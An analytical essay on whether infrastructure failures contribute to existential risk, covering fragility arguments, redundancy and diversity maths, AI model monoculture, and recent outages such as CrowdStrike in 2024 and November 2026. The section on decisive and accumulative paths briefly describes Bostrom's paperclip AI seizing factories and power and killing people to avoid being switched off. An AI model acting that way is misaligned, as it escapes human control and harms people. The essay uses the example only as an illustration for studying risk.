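Krueger treats resilience and preventing extinction as separate kinds of work. They would overlap if a failure of power, water or communications could itself lead to an existential catastrophe, because strengthening a power grid would then also reduce existential risk. Manheim argues that modern technology in general could cause such a failure, and Kasirzadeh argues that AI could. Both arguments face the objection that societies have collapsed many times without humanity dying out.

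### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim hypothesises that collapse approaches certainty if technological development continues indefinitely. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which some new technology devastates civilisation by default. In Manheim's version, each invention may be useful and fairly safe by itself, but danger comes from the number of inventions that depend on one another.

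The argument has five main premises:

1. Efficiency displaces robustness in at least one critical system.
2. The resulting fragility is hard to see.
3. People cannot go back to the older systems.
4. Failures are correlated, or one failure causes the next.
5. Firms spend too little on resilience because it is a public good.

The first premise holds if even one system that everyone needs, such as agriculture, communications or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less robust. Manheim accepts that some inventions improve both efficiency and robustness, such as computing spread over many machines that can take over if one fails. He assumes that economic growth will not make resources so plentiful that spare capacity costs almost nothing.

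Fragility can be hard to see. Car manufacturers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but in 2011 they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut after the tsunami in Japan. Later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers one step further back. Manheim concedes that if hidden weaknesses became easy to find, firms could buy specific backups for each of them. He was writing before AI models became good at finding software flaws, which may weaken his premise that weaknesses are hard to find for software, though not for physical supply chains.

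People often cannot return to an older system because they have thrown the equipment away and the workers who knew how to use it have left. Old software may run only inside a program that imitates an old computer, so it still depends on a new computer. Manheim adds that a serious flaw can go unnoticed for years. By the time it causes a failure, the operator may be four or five versions past the last safe one.

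Failures can be correlated without a shared supplier. The Spectre flaw affected processors of different designs because they all used the technique of guessing which instructions would come next and running them early. A shared supplier can also cause correlated failures, as when an outage at Salesforce, whose software companies use to manage their customers, briefly stopped sales work in many industries.

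The public-good premise is about who bears the cost of a failure. Suppose a water company worth $100 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that would bankrupt it and do another $1 billion of damage to its customers. The company has reason to pay up to $1 million a year to remove the risk, but removing it is worth $11 million a year to society as a whole. Regulation can narrow this gap, as the EU's infrastructure directives try to do. Manheim also worries that moderate investment makes failures rarer but larger, because engineers build more on top of a system that seems reliable.

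These premises make a good case that large failures will keep happening and that some will surprise everyone, but they don't show that collapse is near. Almost any possible disaster becomes nearly certain if technological development continues "indefinitely", as long as the yearly risk does not keep shrinking. For example, a disaster with a constant 0.1 per cent chance each year has a 63 per cent chance of happening within 1,000 years and a 99 per cent chance within about 4,600. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical.

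### A chain of fifty parts

Manheim's formula for a system that needs all its parts can be shortened to 1 − ∏(1 − F<sub>i</sub>), where ∏ means "multiply the terms for all the parts". Suppose a dairy needs 50 things to work, including electricity, a milking machine, refrigerated lorries and ordering software, and each fails in 1 per cent of years. The chance that all 50 work throughout a year is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 60.5 per cent, so the dairy has a 39.5 per cent chance of stopping at some point in the year. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require each part to fail in only about 0.02 per cent of years, a fiftieth as often.

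The formula leaves out how long a failure lasts, as well as substitutes such as milking by hand. A dairy that stops for ten minutes counts the same as one that closes for good. For existential risk, how long a failure lasts matters much more than how often failures happen.

Assuming that failures are independent also hides the worst case. If a single shared fault caused every failure, the dairy would stop in only 1 per cent of years, but all 50 parts would break at once. With independent faults, a bad year usually means one broken part, and the farmer can buy a replacement or borrow one from a neighbour. A shared fault may have broken the neighbour's parts too. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from collapse, because the failures that could cause a collapse may be rare.

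### Hazards and the systems they strike

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas include the condition of a society in their account of the risk it faces:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in a human system, such as buildings that fall down when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, as when those buildings stand in an earthquake zone. Another example of vulnerability is a national electricity grid that is centralised and built the same way throughout, so that a solar flare could disable much of it.

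They sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for frequent food and water. Others exist because nobody built a defence, or because people built something carelessly, such as computer chips that are used worldwide and have a security flaw. A few are deliberate, as when intelligence services keep a flaw in infrastructure software secret so they can use it against other countries. Governments can do little about the need for water, but they could tell utilities about the software flaw immediately.

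If the three factors multiply, halving vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard. But the equation is only a way of organising the subject, since nobody has units for measuring vulnerability across a civilisation. Liu, Lauta and Maas also accept that some hazards would be so powerful that vulnerability would hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable. Krueger would presumably say the same of a superintelligent AI.

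*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025) adds two more elements, amplification and latent risk. Amplification occurs when a system makes the damage much larger than the direct impact. For example, when the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk is a danger that people create now but that becomes active only under some future condition. For example, if governments were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a disaster stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very fast.

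Arnscheidt and colleagues think that the world has become more vulnerable because it is more connected, less diverse and more reliant on advanced technology. Connections also do a lot of good. For example, a country with a bad harvest can import grain. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this trade-off to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. This supports Manheim's view that small failures can become rarer while large ones become more dangerous, but the argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how likely a global collapse is.

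### Decisive and accumulative paths

Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single event rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. He calls it "the decisive moment of human history" in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes. Bostrom's best-known example for AI is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system might take over factories and power supplies to make more paperclips, and kill people because they could switch it off. Kasirzadeh calls this view of AI risk the decisive hypothesis.

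On her accumulative hypothesis, no single AI system has to be that powerful. She compares the build-up of smaller harms to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission is minor but the combined effect can be irreversible.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-written propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into homes and power grids through connected household devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

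In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. People no longer believe official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Automated systems in hospitals and communications make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

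Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than their definitions suggest. Kasirzadeh's path also includes an event that triggers an unrecoverable collapse, and Ord could call that event the decisive moment, just as a bridge that has rusted for 30 years still falls at a particular moment under a particular lorry. The policy question is whether to repair gradual damage as well as prevent the events that could trigger a collapse. Ord recognises gradual harm elsewhere, describing climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices.

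The scenario makes the path easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that the path is likely. Suppose that the attack on three continents has a 5 per cent chance of happening this century. It then has an 80 per cent chance of causing a financial crash, which has a 30 per cent chance of leading to large wars. Those have a 20 per cent chance of bringing down most governments, and there is a 10 per cent chance that civilisation never recovers. These invented figures give

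0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00024,

or about one chance in 4,200. Research on cyberattacks and financial crashes could improve the first two numbers without providing any information about the last one. If the chance of never recovering were 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the total risk would be a hundred times smaller.

Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile two groups who have often treated their concerns as unrelated. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about existential risk, said his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not existentially serious. If social harms can build up into a catastrophe, Hinton has reason to care about them too. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, with separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they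 find.

This would reconcile the two groups only if both thought the accumulative path reasonably likely. Someone who gave it one chance in a million would still rank superintelligence far higher. The possibility of such a path also gives Hinton a reason to care about some social harms more than others. A biased hiring program is unjust, but it probably has little effect on a country's ability to restart its power stations. Gebru could reasonably object that such a harm deserves attention whether or not it contributes to extinction.

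### Whether a collapse would be permanent

The main objection to both hypotheses is that collapse need not lead to extinction. Past civilisations have fallen, and their people or their neighbours built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as the covid-19 pandemic did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly around the world, but trade and daily life recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

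Even very large disasters fall well short of extinction. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's people die, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade, according to *civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum post that summarises his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. A disaster that just met the first condition would leave about seven billion people alive. If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, more than the world's population when farming began.

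Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from a local failure to an existential outcome needs its own evidence. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that a failure would cause extinction has to explain why none of them could survive and adapt. Anyone arguing that it would cause irreversible collapse has to show that survivors could never again build a worthwhile civilisation, even one with different institutions and technology from today's.

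Arnscheidt and colleagues describe a global collapse as a rapid change to a state in which the world can no longer meet most people's basic material needs. They call recovery uncertain, citing Haydn Belfield, who studies collapse and existential risk, and others. Several conditions could make such a collapse permanent.

After a regional disaster, unaffected countries can send food, engineers and equipment. A collapse is much harder to reverse if it reaches every country that makes transformers, fertiliser or medicines, which is why correlated failures matter so much to Manheim's argument.

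**Missing resources.** Early industry grew quickly because each new source of energy helped people obtain more. Survivors might not be able to repeat this, since people have already used most of the easily accessible fossil fuel. Arnscheidt and colleagues, again drawing partly on Belfield, think this could leave humanity permanently without industry. But survivors would also have advantages that the first industrialists lacked, such as libraries, huge amounts of refined metal and the knowledge that electric motors and vaccines work. They might industrialise more slowly, using wood and water power, and a delay of several centuries would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

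Without industrial farming, the world could feed far fewer people, and the survivors might live in isolated groups. A group can die out if it becomes too small for its members to cooperate well enough to feed and protect one another. This cooperation may require many more people than avoiding inbreeding does.

People who survived the collapse might not survive a second disaster. Climate change could make farming harder when they depended on local harvests, or a new disease could arrive after hospitals had closed. Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that a catastrophe could eventually lead to extinction even if it left much of the Earth habitable.

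All of this is speculative, as Arnscheidt and colleagues say of any reasoning about life after a collapse. The evidence seems strong enough to reject the claim that a collapsed society would always recover, but it does not show that permanent collapse is likely. Infrastructure failures could be one cause of a permanent collapse, but they would probably have to affect most of the world and coincide with something that prevented rebuilding, such as war or the loss of industrial knowledge.

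### A month without power across a continent

A month-long blackout across North America, where about 600 million people live, would cause about 26 times as many person-days without power as GovAI's scenario, in which 100 million people lose power for a week. By GovAI's estimate, such a blackout would be roughly 250,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

In a long, continent-wide blackout, taps would run dry in many places because pumps need electricity, and petrol stations could not refuel the lorries that carry food and generator fuel. Hospitals would lose backup power without continued diesel deliveries. Millions of people could die, especially in winter, but that number is a guess because no modern continent has been through anything similar.

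A month-long blackout across North America would still be far from an existential catastrophe. North America has about 7 per cent of the world's population, so even if everyone there died, the toll would be less than half of Bostrom's 15 per cent. Other continents would still have farms, factories and governments, and could send help. The blackout also ends after a month by definition, so engineers restored the system.

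A much worse outcome would require more than the blackout itself. The attackers might physically destroy equipment that takes years to replace, or hit every continent that makes the replacements. A nuclear-armed government might mistake the blackout for the start of an invasion and retaliate. The war would then do most of the damage, though a more resilient grid might have prevented it.

Kasirzadeh would say that a blackout's effects depend on the state of society when it starts. If people trust their government and towns have stored fuel, they may share supplies and wait. In her version of 2040, they might riot, and officials might be unable to tell real reports from false ones. This is plausible, and part of it can be tested. If AI were gradually weakening society's ability to recover, outages of similar size should take longer to repair over time or do more damage. Researchers could look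 for a trend in utilities' records of how long they take to restore power, allowing for differences in weather and equipment. Steadily faster recoveries would count against the hypothesis, at least for electricity. Kasirzadeh calls for this kind of monitoring, along with computer simulations of how harms combine.

### Losing the skills to work without AI

A slow loss of skills would kill nobody at first. Suppose that 200 people in a region know how to run its power network without AI, and that an emergency would require at least 80 of them. The utilities automate the work and stop training replacements, and 5 per cent of the remaining experts leave each year. After 18 years, 79 are left, which is too few for an emergency. Nobody outside the control rooms has noticed, because the power has stayed on.

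This fits Manheim's premises better than the blackout does. Automation saves money, the weakness stays hidden while the system works, and the old method is lost as the people who knew it leave. No single utility suffers all the harm from the lost skills. If many utilities buy the same AI system, one fault could leave them all without it at once.

The loss would still be unlikely to become permanent. Retired engineers could return, new staff could learn from manuals, and other countries might still have people who run their grids by hand. Countries with frequent outages may have an advantage, because their operators and customers get more practice. Permanent collapse is possible, but the AI would have to fail almost everywhere after most of the world had lost the skills, and people would have to be unable to relearn them before shortages of food and water destroyed what was left.

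Skill loss could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without any collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its long-term future, with no realistic way to regain it. People might remain alive and even prosperous. A town that cannot run its water supply without an AI system cannot easily get rid of that system, however badly it behaves.

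Delegating work to AI is not in itself disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress. People may still be able to change suppliers, retrain staff or pass a law. The danger grows as these options disappear, and depending on AI for electricity, water and payments would remove some of the most important ones. This dependence alone would probably not disempower humanity, because people would also have to lose influence over governments, courts and armies.

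A utility could detect the loss of manual skills early by having staff run part of its network by hand for a few days each year and recording how many can still do it. These drills would cost much less than rebuilding the skills after a failure, and they would be useful even if the AI system only broke down for an afternoon.

### If infrastructure carries a small share of the risk

Nobody knows how much infrastructure failures contribute to existential risk. Manheim calls estimating systemic risks an open problem, and Kasirzadeh says the accumulative path is harder to model than a single event. It is still possible to work out what different answers would mean.

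Suppose existential risk from AI over the next century is 10 per cent, as Ord estimates, and two programmes cost the same. The infrastructure programme removes a tenth of whatever part of that risk arises through infrastructure failures, while the AI safety programme removes a hundredth of the rest. The table gives the reduction in total existential risk, in percentage points.

| Share of the risk that runs through infrastructure | Infrastructure programme | AI safety programme |
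|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 per cent | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If the share is 1 per cent, the AI safety programme reduces existential risk about ten times as much as the infrastructure work does. The two reduce it equally when the share is about 9 per cent. Someone who cares only about existential risk should therefore prefer AI safety unless the share is fairly large, or unless infrastructure work is much better at removing its part of the risk.

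Even a small reduction in existential risk is valuable. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves an expected 800,000 lives, without counting future generations. The infrastructure programme also prevents ordinary damage every year, even if no existential catastrophe occurs. A government that was already going to replace its industrial controllers would get the reduction in existential risk at no extra cost.

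The existential benefit should matter more when a government chooses between infrastructure projects. Most spending on reliability goes to shortening common outages, which are expensive but pose no threat to civilisation. Someone worried about permanent collapse would look for projects that help people rebuild, such as printing instructions for restarting a grid, building factories for large transformers in several regions, and teaching farmers to manage without imported fertiliser. These projects may do little in an ordinary year, so a utility that judges every project by its average yearly savings would probably turn them down.

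## What redundancy and diversity protect against

Spare transformers, second data centres and manual controls help only if they still work after the main equipment has failed, and that depends on why it failed. Redundancy is enough when a bearing wears out in one pump, because a second pump can take over. A second pump doesn't help if the same faulty program controls both, so protecting against that failure requires diversity, such as running the pumps on different programs.

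### Independent failures and shared causes

Suppose a water company has a controller that is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and installs an equally reliable backup. The chance that both are down is the chance that the first is down multiplied by the chance that the second is down when the first is. If they fail independently, that second chance is still 1 per cent, so both are down 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

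If the controllers share a flaw, the second of those chances is much higher than 1 per cent. In January 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide after the system that alerts pilots to hazards failed. The fault also disabled the backup, where technicians found the same corrupted file, according to AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights*. The FAA later concluded that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

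Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, β, that disable every copy at once. If each copy is down for a fraction p of the time, then n copies are all down for

βp + [(1 − β)p]<sup>n</sup>

of the time. With two controllers that each fail 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of failures shared, this is 0.001 + 0.009<sup>2</sup> = 0.001081, or about 0.108 per cent.

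| Arrangement | Share of failures in common | Time with no controller | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | – | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two, fully independent | 0% | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two identical | 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| Three identical | 10% | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |
| Two, partly different | 5% | 0.059% | 5.2 hours |

The second controller is still worth buying, but it leaves almost eleven times as much downtime as it would if failures were independent. A third identical controller saves only another 42 minutes a year, because shared failures cause about 8.8 hours of downtime a year however many copies the company buys. Halving the fraction of failures that are shared saves 4.3 hours a year without any extra controllers.

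A backup that is less reliable than the main system can still be a better choice than a second copy of that system. Suppose manual operation fails 3 per cent of the time, because staff are sometimes unavailable or make mistakes, but fails together with the controller for a shared reason only 0.02 per cent of the time. The company then has no working method about 0.049 per cent of the time, less than half the figure for two identical controllers.

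The model's weakness is that β is hard to estimate, because shared failures are too rare for most operators to have good records of them. Engineers commonly use values between about 1 and 10 per cent for hardware. For a flaw in identical software, β is close to 100 per cent, because two copies that receive the same input make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

One way to reduce β for software is to have separate teams write programs for the same task and let the programs vote on the answer. Unless the teams' mistakes are independent, this is less reliable than multiplying the probabilities would suggest. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

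Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to determine from a set of radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, then ran all 27 on one million further tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the 1,255 tests, eight programs failed.

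Some students made the same error in the geometry, while others made different errors that showed up on the same difficult inputs. Errors of the second kind are harder to prevent, because keeping the teams apart doesn't make those inputs easier to handle.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this effect mathematically a year earlier. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

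average of θ<sup>2</sup> = (average of θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ.

Separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult. If each of the hardest 2 per cent of inputs causes half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures, a program fails 1 per cent of the time on average. Two programs chosen at random fail together 0.5 per cent of the time, fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

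Knight and Leveson's counts show that diversity has a large benefit, although their result is sometimes taken as proof that it does not work. A majority vote among three of their programs, chosen at random, would fail about 19 times less often than the average single program. If the programs' mistakes had been independent, the improvement would have been roughly 640-fold. A random pair of programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million, giving a β of about 2 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for two copies of the same program.

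Critics objected that the authors were students and that professional teams with stricter methods might do better. They might, but professionals also find the same cases difficult. A more promising approach is to choose methods with different weaknesses. Unusual network traffic may disrupt two programs at once, but a nurse with a printed list of patients could keep working, even if she would be far slower than the programs on an ordinary day.

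### Monoculture in software and AI models

In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Nearly all personal computers then ran Microsoft Windows, so a program that exploited one flaw could spread between almost any two of them. The group compared this to a farming monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop. They suggested, for example, that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

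Diversity can slow such a program by more than the number of protected machines suggests. Suppose each infected computer reaches an average of 1.8 others before somebody cleans it. If 90 per cent of computers have the flaw, each infection leads to 1.62 more, and one infection leads to about 125 in the tenth round. If only half have it, each leads to 0.9 more and the outbreak dies out. But a program that reaches thousands of others from each infected computer will still infect nearly every vulnerable machine, and an attacker who knows a flaw in each system can attack both.

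The trade association that published the paper had long opposed Microsoft's market power, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's remedies, but the technical argument does not depend on who the dominant supplier is. In October 2026 AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, according to the Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*. Many sites, including government sites, went offline for repairs. PHP is free software that no single company sells, so breaking up a monopoly would not have helped.

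Shared AI models can do harm even when no system fails. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this with a mathematical model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two companies choose from the same applicants, and each can use either its own human evaluators or a more accurate program available to both. If both use the program, an applicant it underrates loses both chances, and the second company gets no independent assessment. Under some conditions, each company gains by using the program whatever the other does, yet together they hire weaker applicants than if neither had used it.

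Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured a related effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently, the comparison Knight and Leveson made for programs. Systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending partly on how developers adapted it.

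Buying from different AI companies may not solve the problem either. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A utility that has one company's model check another's therefore gets less protection than it would if the models made mistakes independently.

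The markets for cloud computing and language models are concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of businesses' spending on access to language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures rely partly on a survey of American companies, so the exact shares are less certain than the finding that a few companies receive most of the spending.

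Market shares are only a rough guide to how much would fail at once. An operator may buy AI services from two companies that both rent computers from Amazon. But one cloud company can run its regions so separately that a fault in Virginia doesn't reach Frankfurt. To know its β, an operator has to trace what each supplier depends on, and suppliers often keep that confidential.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

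On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's investigation found that a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied data for only 20. When a rule first used the 21st field, Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, so Windows crashed too, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

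CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Because Falcon's main buyers were large organisations, these included machines at airlines, banks and emergency call centres. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues later detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe, although CrowdStrike disputed their conclusions.

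A hospital with two servers in two buildings could have lost both if both ran Falcon on Windows. Buying the servers from different manufacturers would not have helped, because the flaw was in the software. Computers running Apple's or Linux operating systems kept working. Diversity helps only in the part of a system where the fault occurs, and few people would have guessed in advance that this would be the security software.

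Sending an update to a few machines first also limits the damage a faulty one can do, and it is cheaper than buying a second security product. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 devices would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Customers could already delay new versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon software, but the faulty file was a type of rapid update that went to everyone. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates too. When an update protects against an attack already in progress, however, staging leaves the machines updated last exposed for longer.

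### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, the personnel software company Workday, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. Many people suspected AI-driven attacks, but Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that every affected organisation denied that a hack was the root problem. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the House of Representatives that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

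The Microsoft outage lasted roughly 36 hours and reached 70 countries, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden software defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their email. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), citing Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, reports that the defect had been present since July and that tests had missed it because they used different traffic and mostly older, less powerful servers.

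Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, which left each remaining server with about 16 per cent more work. Fifteen hours earlier, the Teams messaging service had also switched to this gateway from another. When American usage peaked, servers began to freeze. Microsoft's system automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze as well, until more than 80 per cent had stopped responding. The beta-factor model leaves out this sort of cascade, in which each failure puts more strain on the remaining copies.

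A second, differently built gateway helped Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recover first, while the email service could not move to it and had to wait for repairs, according to Head Topics' *Microsoft365大規模障害の原因は設計上の欠陥と負荷集中による連鎖停止* (2026), a Japanese aggregator's summary of Microsoft's account.

The air traffic failure began with the replacement of an ageing copper telephone line. On 13 November, a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, where an attempt in October had failed. He did not know the main fibre-optic line was faulty. Texas Public Radio reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress the technician forced the change through and set off a cascade on the backup copper line. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres and stopped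 departures for more than four hours (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

L3Harris blames the outage on an incompatibility between two types of router, while the maker of the new router says it worked as the installer had configured it. If L3Harris is right, the mixture of equipment was part of the problem. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers to Juniper devices, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. That would remove any incompatibility between the two types, but a flaw in the Juniper devices could then affect the entire network. After the outage, the FAA had to switch off one function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

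Neither of these outages fits the popular explanation that organisations broke their systems while hurrying to fix flaws that AI had discovered. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report in The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given this explanation to members of Congress. The report relied on three anonymous sources, and Stanciuc's publication had not verified it. But Microsoft's defect dated from July, well before the patching rush of October. The FAA's contractor was replacing the copper line because it was due to be discontinued, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

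The public evidence for this explanation is much stronger for the NSA than for the banks. Conservative Free Press' *Legacy Tech Blindsides NSA*, which relays reporting by CBS News and Fox Business, quotes Clayton as saying that some NSA systems did not restart as expected after being patched for the PHP flaws. Chase mentioned only a "software bug", and Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained to ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

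So at least one outage, and perhaps several, came from defensive repairs. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its monthly update for October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Arun Sundararajan, who studies technology at New York University, told ABC News that detecting flaws had become dramatically easier, but correcting them had not improved as much. AI can therefore contribute to an outage without attacking anything, by finding flaws faster than operators can test the repairs.

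The week is weaker evidence that outages in general are becoming more common. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, logged 6.4 million American reports in a week. But according to Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

### When a backup causes the failure

Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose work Jackson draws on, doubted that adding safety devices always makes a system safer. Each device adds parts that can interact with the rest in unexpected ways. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he discusses the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit. A piece of metal from a safety feature that the designers had added late came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

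Redundancy can also contribute to outages in computer systems. Workday's outage began during a test of its disaster-recovery site, when services there suddenly connected to the live databases, according to Hindustan Times. Workday shut customers out while it checked the data. In October 2025, a major outage at Amazon's cloud business began with a system for updating internet addresses. Amazon had placed three independent copies of part of this system in separate locations for resilience. One copy ran late and applied an old set of addresses just as another was deleting old sets, which left an important database service with no address.

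With the beta-factor figures, a small added risk can cancel the benefit of another copy. Suppose each controller, simply by being connected, has a 0.01 per cent chance of disabling the others. The total chance of failure is then about 0.128 per cent with two controllers and 0.130 per cent with three. The third controller makes the system slightly more likely to fail, even though it works as well as the others.

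The political scientist Scott Sagan added two human problems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on whether more guards make nuclear plants safer. People may put in less effort when they believe somebody else is also watching, and organisations may take bigger risks because they trust the backup. He also noted that every additional guard is another person who might help a thief.

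The booster joint that failed on Challenger had a second rubber seal as a backup. NASA recognised in 1982 that the second seal might not work if the joint opened too far, but some later documents still described the joint as redundant. The two seals were also made of the same material, and the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

An untested backup can give the same false confidence. After an outage in Dallas in September 2025, the FAA said that L3Harris had "failed to ensure that redundancies in the system functioned properly", according to AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*. Regular tests would reveal such failures, but Workday's experience shows that the tests have to be isolated from live systems.

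Diversity also has drawbacks. A company that runs two operating systems has two sets of patches to test each month, and its staff need to know both systems. It may also lose discounts for buying in bulk. If the same few engineers look after both systems, each may get less care, and the extra faults could outweigh the benefit of the systems sharing a smaller fraction of their faults.

Diversity also does little to keep data secret. If two different systems both hold patients' records, and an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into each, the chance that the records leak is about 2 per cent. The second system makes the records more available to doctors but also easier to steal. A hospital might therefore use the second system to hold only the few details it needs in an emergency, such as allergies and current medicines.

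These objections are stronger against unlimited redundancy than against redundancy itself. If an hour without a controller costs the water company $100,000, the second controller in the earlier example saves about $7.8 million a year. A third saves about $70,000 a year, which may not pay for its maintenance. Halving the shared fraction saves about $430,000 a year, so the company should be willing to spend several times as much on making its two controllers different as on buying a third. Many organisations do the opposite, perhaps because ordering a third copy is easier than finding a shared dependency.

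### Preparing for lost functions

An operator cannot design a separate backup for every possible cause of failure, but it can list the functions that have to continue, decide how long people can manage without each one, and arrange another way to perform it. Igor Linkov, Benjamin Trump and other resilience researchers call this approach threat-agnostic because it starts from the loss of a function, whatever the cause.

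A town might make a list like this:

| Function | Other way to perform it | What it must not share with the main system |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital power | Diesel generators with stored fuel | A basement that floods, the same remote-control software |
| Patient records | Printed summaries, renewed daily | The hospital network and its login system |
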